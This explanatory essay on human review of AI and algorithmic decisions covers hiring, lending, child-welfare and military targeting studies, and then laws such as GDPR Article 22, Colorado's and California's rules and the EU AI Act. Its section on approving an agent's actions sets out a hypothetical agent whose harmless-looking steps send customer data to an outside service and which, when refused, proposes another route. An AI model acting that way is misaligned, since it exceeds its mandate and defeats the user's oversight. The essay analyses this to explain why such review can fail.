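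In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Armed Conflict* (2019), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wrote that better analysis from decision-support systems could help commanders comply with the law and reduce the risk to civilians, but that the same kind of analysis could also lead to wrong decisions and unlawful attacks. The ICRC therefore wants these systems to support human judgement, not replace it, which requires more than human approval at the end.

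The most detailed public allegations of harm concern Israel's war in Gaza, and Israel disputes them. *'Lavender'* (2024), by the journalist Yuval Abraham in *+972 Magazine*, cites six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who said a system of that name had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said a check of a sample had put its error rate at about 10%, which would mean up to 3,700 wrongly marked people if it applied to the whole list. Some officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly confirming that the person was a man.

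The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently. No public audit has settled which account is right.

If the officers' account is accurate, the system nominated people who were not militants, and reviewers approved nominations without checking the evidence. The officers also said commanders had set a policy permitting strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for one junior militant. Even perfect identification by the system and the reviewers would not have saved those civilians. Israel disputes this part of the account too.

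A nomination differs from an automatic rejection because the reviewer sees the case and can stop the attack. Perfect review would, in principle, prevent every attack on a wrongly nominated person, but the reviewer may have only the intelligence that the software used. If that intelligence is wrong and nobody can get an independent source, extra time helps little.

Faster nomination can also make the final review worse. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that critics raised this concern at a September hearing in Washington. Suppose a team has ten analyst-hours a day to check targets. With 100 nominations it can spend six minutes on each, but with 1,000 it has only 36 seconds. A reviewer who then approves a bad target may look careless, although the cause was a decision to increase nominations without adding analysts.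 To restore the six minutes, the team would need ten times as many analysts or a limit on how many targets the software may propose.

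## How much do human reviewers at the last step change?

A reviewer with enough time may still approve bad recommendations and reject good ones. Review corrects a system only if the reviewer rejects its bad recommendations more often than its good ones. Suppose one reviewer follows 90% of a system's good recommendations and 30% of its bad ones, while another follows 60% of both. If most recommendations are good, the second reviewer disagrees with the system more often, but is no more likely to reject a bad recommendation than a good one. To judge a final review, we need to know which recommendations reviewers override as well as how many.

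### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether people stop an AI system from discriminating. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany play the part of applicants. The applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, which stood in for work performance. They also received 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and chose how much to give back, as if repaying a loan.

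The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. A "fair" AI used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" AI also used gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Finally, 1,411 human resources (HR) and banking professionals from the two countries each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic one. The researchers told those with an AI which one they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose had done well.

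Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, the professionals chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, although the researchers had predicted that people would follow the fair AI more.

The advice still affected who was successful. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into discrimination against women. The project's longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), gives a milder version of the last result, in which the generic AI reduced the overall preference for women and reversed it among male professionals. In both accounts, the generic AI moved choices towards men.

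The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italian applicants. This effect was greater among Italian professionals, who had shown no bias against Italians when deciding alone. The fair AI did not remove German professionals' existing bias against Italians. It ignored nationality, but the professionals could still see it.

Advice that people follow only slightly more often than chance can still change many outcomes if it pushes decisions in the same direction. For example, if lenders choose between a man and a woman 1,000 times, raising the chance that they choose the man from 48% to 53% would give men about 50 more loans.

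Overriding the AI also lowered returns. Bankers using the generic AI got back an average of 109.8 units on each 100-unit loan, about the same as bankers without AI, who did no better than random choice. Always following the generic AI would have returned 119.8. The AI's advantage may be overstated, because the researchers had too little data to test the models on a separate group of applicants. Still, the professionals' overrides didn't prevent discrimination or improve their results.

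The experiment was a hard test of human judgement because the professionals saw only the characteristics that the generic AI had already used. A real recruiter can also phone a referee or ask a candidate to explain a gap in a CV.

Gaudeul and colleagues found that professionals who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to follow its recommendations than those who did not. Participants also rated the two AIs as equally fair, even though they knew which one they had.

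### Mild bias and severe bias

In another experiment, people followed the AI much more closely. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 online participants in the United States to shortlist candidates for 16 jobs, such as nurse practitioner and housekeeper. For each job, participants saw five invented CVs: four from about equally qualified men, two of them white and two from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and one from an unqualified man. They had four minutes to choose three candidates. Anyone who left out the unqualified man had to choose more men from one group than the other.

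Each participant did this once without advice and then once each with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased advice. The researchers simulated the advice. They based the moderate bias on preferences they had measured in three real language models, and for some participants they reversed its direction. Under severe bias, the simulated AI recommended only white candidates or only candidates from the other group. The results for high-status jobs were as follows:

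| Simulated advice | Advice that favoured white candidates | Estimated chance that a participant chose mostly white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

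Participants did not measurably reduce the moderate bias. They resisted the severe bias a little, but still followed it about 90% of the time. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), lead author Kyra Wilson concludes that people accept an AI's biases unless the biases are obvious. A moderate bias is hard to notice because it is a tendency across many shortlists. Each participant saw only one shortlist with moderately biased advice, so the experiment can't show whether a recruiter who saw hundreds of shortlists would notice the pattern.

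The recommendations influenced even people who rated them as poor. When the recommendations were severely biased against white candidates for high-status jobs, these people were about 45% less likely to choose mostly white candidates than when they had no recommendations.

Wilson and colleagues also had some participants take a test of unconscious associations between race and status before they chose. This seemed to increase the selection of candidates who did not fit the stereotype by about 13%. But none of the direct comparisons between the groups was statistically significant, so this is weak evidence for using such tests to train reviewers.

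Differences in design may explain much of the gap between the 90% in Wilson's study and the 55% in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. Wilson's candidates were equally qualified, so participants had little reason to reject the AI's suggestion. The European professionals compared applicants who differed in education, income and interview score, and they had money at stake. Wilson's results show that AI advice can decide a close case, but not that people would follow it over a clearly better candidate.

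### What recruiters say about their own control

In both experiments, people received a finished recommendation that they could accept or reject. Recruiters who use generative AI may have no such recommendation to reject, because the AI has written the material they base their own judgement on.

Surati and colleagues interviewed 22 recruiters. One has an AI tool summarise each candidate's answers and passes the summary to the hiring manager. A full transcript exists, but he said it was "very uncommon" for anyone to read it. Another asks a bot to summarise a candidate's experience with large clients, then pastes the result into the scorecard. A third uses an AI filter for the first screening and feels no need to check whom it rejects. A director whose team uses Gemini to write its interview questions and rubrics said the team does not use AI for any "real decisions in hiring".

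A hiring manager who reads only an AI summary of an interview can reject the candidate, but can't see a good answer that the summary left out. The manager may also feel entirely free to decide, because the summary makes no recommendation. This could explain why recruiters believe they have final authority even when AI has shaped the criteria, the questions and the record of the answers.

Interviews are a good way to discover such arrangements, which a company's official description of its hiring process may omit. They can also show what people believe about their work and why they adopted a tool. Several recruiters said their employers had told them to use more AI, so letting it write summaries was not always their own choice.

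An employer could measure how much a summary changes who gets hired by randomly giving some managers the AI's summary and others the full transcript, then comparing their choices. The 22 recruiters in Surati and colleagues' study are not a representative sample of the profession. The researchers messaged 560 people, included only those who used generative AI for hiring, and recruited 19 participants this way. Three participants withheld details because of company policy. The Joint Research Centre's finding about self-reports is another reason not to treat a feeling of control as a measure of actual control.

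### What the wider research supports

Many governments rely on human review even though the evidence for it is weak. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policy documents, including laws, bills and official guidance. He found that they rarely cite evidence that human oversight protects people. Those that discuss research usually warn that people rely too much on algorithms.

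Green concludes that the vast majority of research suggests people can't reliably perform the oversight that these policies require. He defines human oversight as a person's judgement about a single prediction or decision as the algorithm produces it, so his conclusion doesn't cover audits or other checks on a system as a whole. He also argues that requiring human oversight can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable, and he would prefer institutions to justify an algorithm publicly before using it.

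People can also add their own biases when they override a system. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites research on bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. This contributed to a wider racial gap in jailing after the state introduced the scores. The paper also cites a study of sentencing in Maryland, where human errors had produced some wrong recommendations. Judges tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations, but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences.

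Some reviewers do catch errors, as Green's word "reliably" allows. De-Arteaga and colleagues found some among the call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that gives each case a risk score from 1 to 20. If the tool scored the risk of a child's removal from home at 18 or more, it labelled the investigation mandatory, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to drop the case.

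A technical fault then caused some database queries to return zeros, so the tool showed wrong scores for some families. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and what the workers had done. Their data covered 11,802 cases from before and after the tool was introduced.

Workers investigated 66% of cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. The 66% includes the mislabelled cases, so the gap between correctly and mistakenly labelled cases is larger than nine points.

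The workers were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases shown with a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Of the investigated cases in that range, social workers accepted for services more than half of those that should have scored higher, compared with 15% of the others.

The workers paid some attention to the tool. After it was introduced, they investigated 71% of the highest-risk cases, up from 58%, while their investigation rate across all cases stayed at around 45%.

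The correction was only partial, since most families with a mistaken mandatory label were still investigated. Workers were also well placed to notice this error, because they could open the county's records and see family history that the tool had missed. A flaw in the model's design, such as using medical spending as a measure of illness, would leave nothing missing from any individual file. The Allegheny results do not show that workers would catch a flaw like that.

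### Recruiters who can look beyond the list

A recent Danish study gives another example of people improving on an AI's choices. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies handled between April 2023 and July 2025 at Jobindex, a job portal and recruitment agency where Kaya works. For each vacancy, an AI recommends 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters can choose people from this list, search the whole database themselves, or do both. They contact about 23 people per vacancy on average.

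Kaya and Bogers divided women's chance of selection by men's, so a ratio of 1 means equal chances. They inferred the gender of many candidates from their first names.

| Candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| The AI's top recommendations | 0.71 |
| Those recruiters contacted from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| Those recruiters then found by searching | 0.88 |
| Everyone contacted after a recruiter used the list | 0.85 |
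| Everyone contacted when a recruiter ignored the list | 0.81 |

Recruiters closed a little over a quarter of the AI's gap between women and men by choosing selectively from the list. Adding candidates from their own searches brought the total to about half. A recruiter who could only approve or reject names on the list would not have found those extra candidates.

The first four rows cover the same 37,070 vacancies, and the last row covers 21,695 others. Recruiters decided when to use the AI, partly based on the industry and how difficult the vacancy seemed, so the difference between 0.85 and 0.81 may come from the vacancies rather than the AI. The ratios also don't show whether recruiters chose better candidates, and Jobindex does not know who was eventually hired.

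The recruiters' motives are unclear. Jobindex hides names, photos and gender, so recruiters couldn't simply look for women. Kaya and Bogers suggest that closer scrutiny produces more balanced choices, because the gender balance improved at each step, from the CVs recruiters saw to those they opened to the people they contacted. They did not test this explanation separately.

### Approving an agent's actions

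An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as reading files, running commands and sending messages. Many agents ask the user for permission before some of these actions, so a single task can require the user's approval many times.

A high approval rate can come from careful users as well as careless ones, since most requests may be harmless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. One user refuses only the harmful ones. Another refuses 10 requests at random, and will usually approve every harmful one. Both approve 99% of requests, so to distinguish them we would need to know how often each approves a harmful request.

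Even a careful user may have trouble recognising a harmful request, because the harm can come from a combination of actions. For example, an employee might ask an agent why a customer report runs slowly. The agent asks to read the customer database, then to copy some records into a temporary file, and later to upload that file to an outside service that diagnoses slow software. Each step makes sense for the task, but together they send customer data outside the company. When the agent asks to upload the file, the screen may show only the file's name, and the employee may not remember what it contains.

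The earlier step here is the agent's plan, which determines which requests reach the user and which alternatives the user never sees, such as testing the report with invented records. If the user refuses the upload, the plan stays in place and the agent may propose another way to send the same file. The user would be more likely to notice the problem if the agent first showed which data it intended to use and where it would send them. The user would also need a way to check that the agent's later actions matched the plan.

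The recruiter who advanced her screening agent's choices "almost blindly" told Surati and colleagues that "the bot is only gonna do what I tell the bot to do". But an instruction usually sets a goal and leaves many of the steps open, so an agent can do what the user asked in a way the user would have rejected.

### When reviewers correct mistakes

The workers in Allegheny and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could both reject a score, but only the Allegheny workers were selective, so formal authority does not explain the difference. The Allegheny workers had the original call and the county's records, while the professionals had only the information the AI had already used. Independent information gives a reviewer a reason to doubt one recommendation more than another. De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to this information helped, along with the time to use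 it and the freedom to disagree.

Reviewers also need to be able to bring back good candidates that an earlier step removed, as the Danish recruiters could. Someone still has to compare results across groups to detect a small bias spread over many cases.

Professionals in the Joint Research Centre's follow-up interviews said they did not know whether their own decisions or the AI's were right, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override it. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the project, recommends giving decision-makers such guidance and data on their own performance. The experiment did not test whether this would help.

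Another option is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's advice. The employer can then see how far and in which direction the advice moves them. Neither the Joint Research Centre nor Wilson and colleagues tested this order for the same candidates. At Jobindex, recruiters who looked at the AI's list first still went on to find a more balanced group by themselves. But a first judgement is independent only if the material behind it is independent of the AI too. A manager who reads an AI's summary and scores it with an AI's rubric has already taken in much of the AI's influence before seeing a recommendation.

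These comparisons can't show how much each condition contributes, because the studies differ in many ways. The conditions may also weaken over time. The Allegheny workers had learned to assess families before the tool arrived, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. Surati and colleagues found signs that recruiters, especially junior ones, were losing skills as they relied on AI. A final review that works when a system is new could therefore become less effective as experienced staff leave, even if the procedure stays the same.

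## Which step do laws on automated decisions regulate?

Several laws rely on human reviewers to protect people from automated decisions, and some stop applying once a human is sufficiently involved. To tell which step such a law regulates, we have to separate its trigger from its duties, because they can fall at different steps. The trigger is the condition that brings a system or organisation under the law, and the duties are what the organisation must then do. For example, a law might apply only when a company rejects an applicant, yet require the company to have tested its screening filter a year earlier. Another might cover every filter but require nothing until a rejected applicant complains.

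### Europe's rule on "solely" automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right works as a prohibition, so an organisation may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

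The word "solely" matters most when a process involves both a computer and a person. Suppose a credit agency scores a borrower automatically, and a bank employee then refuses the loan because the score is low. If only the refusal counts as a decision, the employee's involvement might take the whole process outside Article 22.

A German case tested this. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96% and outlined how it calculated scores, but it kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only sent information to its business partners, and that they made the actual decisions.

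The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. OQ appealed, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether a score could itself be a decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU considered the conditions of Article 22 in turn. It held that "decision" is broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. SCHUFA produced that result by automated profiling, which satisfied the word "solely". The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the applicant's score was low. Because the lender "draws strongly" on the score, the CJEU concluded that the score itself significantly affects the borrower and is a decision under Article 22.

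The CJEU supported this reading by considering what would happen if scoring were only preparation for a decision. The GDPR entitles people subject to an automated decision to meaningful information about its logic. SCHUFA would not owe OQ this information, because it would have made no decision. The lender might owe it to her but generally could not provide it, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Both companies could follow the rules without anyone explaining the score to her. The court called this a gap in legal protection and saw a risk that companies would circumvent Article 22.

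The ruling applied the rules on automated decisions to the agency's score instead of the lender's refusal, so some duties now apply when the score is produced. SCHUFA can produce such scores only under one of the three exceptions. If it relies on a national law, that law must require sound statistical methods, steps to reduce errors and measures against discrimination. Such requirements can help even people who never contest a refusal.

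The "draws strongly" test resembles a test of causal leverage, but a score with little leverage can pass it. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores, but would have refused 90 of them anyway because their incomes are too low. Dropping the score would change at most five outcomes, even though refusal almost always follows a low score. The judges relied on how often refusals followed low scores, which is understandable because a court can rarely find out what lenders would have done without the scores.

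AI advice can also affect outcomes when people do not draw strongly on it, as with the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, where the advice changed which groups succeeded.

Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) welcomes the ruling but points out that whether a score counts as a decision depends on whether each bank relies on it alone or treats it as one factor among several. This creates a practical difficulty because the credit agency must inform people before it processes their data, when it may not know how its customers will use the score. One solution would be to treat every credit agency score as a decision. The article compares this with the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose scores, and the main factors that lowered them, regardless of how customers use the scores.

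The reasoning about the gap also requires two separate companies. A bank that calculates its own scores has the information an applicant would need. In that case, the outcome is more likely to depend on whether an employee reviewed the application properly, as with the British manager who only glanced at candidates with red scores.

### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of changes to the EU's data and AI laws. It would have restated Article 22 as a list of situations in which companies may make solely automated decisions. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that this moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposal would also have widened the contract exception, so that a lender could treat automation as "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made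 the same decision.

The member states, negotiating through the Council of the EU, resisted the first change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a spring Council draft that appeared to drop it. The next draft kept the prohibition and its limited exemptions, according to an explanatory note from April, the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). The version of 21 May, the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. But its explanatory text largely accepts the Commission's view of contracts. Under that text, a company may automate a decision that a human could make, though it should choose the less intrusive of two equally effective automated methods.

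The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Daten-Omnibus* that the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, after which the institutions still have to reach a compromise. The proposal is not yet law, so the existing Article 22 still applies.

The Commission's proposal and the Council's May draft both keep the word "solely", so neither would undo the SCHUFA ruling's treatment of scores. Both would make it easier for a company to use the contract exception once Article 22 applies. The safeguards for that exception are human intervention and the chance to contest a decision, so protection would depend more on rejected applicants asking for it.

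### California narrows its trigger

California's privacy regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, spent almost two years deciding which tools its rules on automated decisions should cover.

| Version | What the technology has to do |
|---|---|
| First draft, late 2023 | Make or execute a decision, or facilitate a human's decision |
| Formal proposal, November 2024 | Execute a decision, replace a human's decision, or substantially facilitate one by supplying a key factor |
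| Final rules, September 2025 | Replace or substantially replace a human's decision, so that the business decides without human involvement |

Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, argued that the earlier definitions would cover routine software and cost too much. Alastair Mactaggart, an agency board member who had led the campaign for the state's privacy law, also criticised the proposal as too broad. In April 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom warned the agency about unintended consequences and substantial costs. Unions and privacy groups wanted to keep the wider definition, partly because an employer might avoid a narrow one by adding a nominal human reviewer.

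The final rules make that kind of avoidance harder. They count a human as involved only if that person knows how to interpret the tool's output, reviews it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A manager who approves rejections without reading the files would fail this test. But reviewers can pass it without catching mistakes. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment might well have passed, although their overrides did not prevent discrimination.

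California's final rules cover less of what happens at Lender A than the 2024 proposal would have. Lender A is the invented lender whose filter declines some applicants and whose officer sees the scores of the rest. The final rules still cover the filter, because nobody reviews the applicants it declines. They don't cover the score's influence on an officer who reviews each file properly, which the 2024 proposal would have covered if the score was a key factor in the officer's decisions. In the terms used earlier, the final rules cover the score's direct effect but leave out much of its indirect effect.

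California does, however, impose some duties well before any individual decision, though only for tools that meet its narrow definition. A business must assess the risks before it starts using a covered tool for a significant decision, such as one about a job or a loan, and before it processes personal information to train such a tool. From January 2027 it must notify people before using the tool, explain on request how it was used, and in many cases let them opt out.

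Another state agency, the Civil Rights Council, kept the broader scope in its employment regulations, which have been in force since October 2025. They apply existing discrimination law to computer systems that make or facilitate a decision about a job, and a court can consider whether an employer tested for bias. An employer whose recruiters carefully review an AI's ranking may therefore fall outside the privacy rules but still have a good reason to test the ranking for bias.

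### Colorado keeps a broad trigger and drops the early checks

Colorado changed its law in nearly the opposite way. In 2024 it passed a broad act on high-risk AI, then postponed its start from February to June 2026. *Senate Bill 26-189* replaces that act with new rules for decisions made from January 1, 2027. Both acts concern consequential decisions in areas such as employment, lending, housing and health care.

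| | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | AI makes a decision or is a substantial factor in it | An automated output is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome |
| Duties before use | Reasonable care against discrimination, a risk management programme and an impact assessment | Documentation from the developer and a notice to consumers |
| Duties during use | Yearly impact assessments and yearly checks for discrimination | Records that show compliance |
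| Duties after an adverse decision | Reasons, correction of data and an appeal, with human review if technically feasible | An explanation, correction of data and human review if commercially reasonable |

The new trigger clearly covers steps before the final decision. An output can affect a decision by "constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" or otherwise meaningfully altering how someone makes it. The law still covers the tool if a human signs off at the end. A ranking that determines which CVs a recruiter opens should count, and so should a score that makes a loan officer more doubtful.

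The two triggers differ in a small but potentially important way. Under the 2024 act, a factor was substantial if it assisted in making a decision and was capable of altering the outcome, whereas the new act requires that the output actually affect the outcome. A company can often judge what a tool is capable of before using it, but it may learn only afterwards, if at all, whether an output changed a decision. The attorney general may write rules with presumptions and examples, which could make this easier to establish.

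The larger change is that the new act doesn't require impact assessments, whereas the 2024 act required most companies using high-risk AI to assess its effects before anyone complained. Developers must still tell customers about a tool's intended uses, known limitations, categories of training data and significant updates. But a company that receives a list of a tool's known risks has no duty under the act to test whether those risks are occurring among its own applicants.

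Most of the protections an affected person can use apply after an adverse outcome. Within 30 days, the company must describe the decision and the tool's role in it, and explain how to exercise the person's rights. The person can then ask to correct inaccurate data, though not scores or predictions, and to have a human review the decision. The reviewer must have authority and training, consider the primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the tool's output, and not accept that output by default. These requirements fit the evidence on what helps reviewers catch mistakes.

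Individual review helps only those who ask for it. Lender A wrongly refuses 222 people, and halving its filter's error rate would prevent 81 of those refusals. If one in ten of the 222 asked for a review and the reviewer corrected every mistake, 22 people would benefit. For review to help as many people as the improved filter, more than a third of the 222 would have to ask for one and succeed.

The act leaves companies with a reason to check their tools before using them in decisions. Developers and users of a tool can both be liable under Colorado's existing discrimination law, in proportion to their fault. A contract between them generally cannot shift the cost of one party's own discrimination to the other, so a careful employer might keep testing its tools. This incentive is weaker when nobody can see a pattern of discrimination clearly enough to sue. The act also creates no new right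 for individuals to sue over missing notices or reviews. Only the attorney general can enforce those duties, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. The Colorado General Assembly gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for this work in the first financial year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

### What Colorado's exclusions leave out

The exclusions matter as much as the trigger because several concern early steps. One exempts any tool that an individual uses solely to "summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. A second exempts similar uses, but only if the system produces no score, ranking or other inference that materially influences the outcome. The first has no such condition, so if it applies to hiring, the law would not cover an AI summary of an interview, even if the summary omitted the candidate's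 best answer and the manager read nothing else.

The first exclusion refers to "human review of administrative processing", and a court could decide that judging a job interview is not administrative processing. Whether the exclusion covers some of the tools that recruiters described to Surati and colleagues, such as the bot that summarises candidates' experience, may depend on how a court reads this phrase.

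A separate exclusion covers general chatbots if nobody contracts, markets, configures or intends them for consequential decisions and their usage policy prohibits such use. If a manager ignores the policy and asks a chatbot to compare two candidates, the manager presumably intends to use the answer in a decision, which should bring the chatbot back under the law. But the developer would have little reason to provide the documentation an employer needs to check the tool, because it never offered the chatbot for that purpose.

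Advertising and search also fall outside the act's definition of a consequential decision. The act may therefore not cover software that chooses who sees a job advert or that finds candidates in a database, even though this software affects who is considered at every later step. An exclusion for fraud prevention might also apply to a model that selects benefit claimants for investigation, like Rotterdam's.

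Hospitals and other organisations covered by the main federal health privacy law are exempt from most of the act, except when they make employment decisions. A Colorado hospital that used a score like the one Obermeyer and colleagues studied would mainly have to give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies. That notice would not reveal that the score predicted spending instead of illness. If the hospital used AI to decide who qualifies for financial assistance, it would have to give patients more information and tell them how to request a human review.

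These exclusions have a reasonable purpose, since without them a company might have to send legal notices just for translating a letter or sorting files by date. But the exclusions often depend on the kind of task, and the same kind of task can be trivial in one process and decisive in another.

### The EU AI Act and "preparatory" tasks

The EU's AI Act classifies systems by their intended purpose. It lists uses that are normally high-risk, including placing targeted job adverts, filtering applications, evaluating candidates and assessing creditworthiness. The list therefore covers hiring filters even when a human makes the final choice, as well as the job adverts that Colorado's law leaves out.

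Article 6(3) then exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. A system can qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a human has completed, checks past decisions for unusual patterns without replacing or influencing them without proper human review, or helps prepare for an assessment. The act's explanatory text gives indexing files and translating documents as examples of preparatory tasks.

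The act prevents the most direct conflict with the CJEU's SCHUFA ruling, although its exemption may seem to bring back the argument that the court rejected. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, so it cannot use the exemption. Profiling means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or performance at work. This includes both SCHUFA's scores and an ordinary ranking of job applicants.

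Other steps are harder to classify. A tool that writes a scoring rubric for a job doesn't evaluate any particular person, so its provider could argue that it performs a preparatory task, even though the rubric determines which answers earn points. A transcription tool might also look preparatory, even if its errors lower some applicants' ratings, as in Gaube and colleagues' example. Whether either tool materially influences decisions depends on the rest of the pipeline, which its provider may not know well.

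The provider first judges for itself whether a listed system is exempt. If it decides so, it must document why before putting the system on the market, and authorities can ask for the document or challenge the conclusion. This is a kind of early check, but its quality depends on whether the provider has thought about what its customers will do with the output.

Once a system is high-risk, many of the duties fall on the provider before anyone uses it. Article 10, on data, requires providers to examine their design choices, possible biases and assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. A company that used medical spending to represent illness would have to consider that assumption, which caused the disparity in Obermeyer and colleagues' study. Providers must also manage risks and test their systems for accuracy. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can perform many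 kinds of task.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people responsible must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, avoid relying on it too much, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Providers must therefore prepare for oversight when they design the system, but the oversight itself happens during use.

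Neither article requires an organisation to show that its overseers catch a minimum share of errors. An operator could have training, a clear interface and a stop button, and still approve most of the system's bad recommendations. The duties on data and testing matter partly because they don't depend on that operator. If the provider finds a biased label before release, it can correct the scores that every later reviewer will see.

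The EU has delayed these duties. The rules for listed high-risk uses were due to apply in August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) explained that legislators had separated these delays from the rest of the omnibus because the original deadline was close. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced its approval in June, and Cornelißen reports that the changes took effect in July. Until December 2027, an EU employer that uses AI to rank applicants is still subject to data protection and discrimination law, but the AI Act's most relevant duties on the ranking tool do not apply.

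### New York City audits the tool

New York City's Local Law 144 looks like the most direct attempt to move a check to an earlier step. The law, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, or how highly it scores them. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates in advance that it will use the tool.

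The law covers screening, so an employer cannot avoid it merely by having a manager choose among the finalists. But under the city's rules, whether a screening tool is covered depends on how much the employer then relies on its output. The output must be the only factor, count for more than any other criterion, or overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. If a recruiter gives a score and a CV equal weight, the employer may conclude that it needs no audit. The same product can therefore require an audit at one company but not at another.

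Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, searched 391 employers' websites for the required documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. A missing report does not prove that an employer broke the law, because the employer may use no automated tool or may have decided that the law does not cover its tool. An outsider usually cannot tell which explanation is right.

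Even an audit that meets the requirements can miss a problem. In some circumstances an employer can rely on an audit that uses data from several employers, and pooling can hide disparities at particular positions, as the pymetrics data showed. The law also sets no level of disparity at which an employer must stop using a tool, although discrimination law still applies.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, found in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) that the city department responsible for enforcement relied mainly on complaints. The department received only two about these tools between July 2023 and June 2025. When the Comptroller's auditors made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, staff sent 75% of them to the wrong place. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the auditors reviewed the same companies and found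 at least 17 potential cases.

The gap between one and 17 suggests that the department's reviews were weak, though the auditors described their cases as potential, not proven, violations. Better reviews would help even if the law stayed the same. Waiting for complaints is a poor way to enforce this kind of duty, because candidates screened out by a tool may never learn that the employer used one, especially if the employer also failed to send the required notice.

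## What does testing a finished AI model miss?

New York's audits compare the results a hiring tool produces but don't examine how its maker built it. Developers of large AI models rely heavily on the same approach, called behavioural evaluation, in which a tester gives the finished model questions and tasks and scores what it does. Testers can learn little from the score about how the model came to behave that way, which can matter in situations nobody tested.

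### How training shapes behaviour

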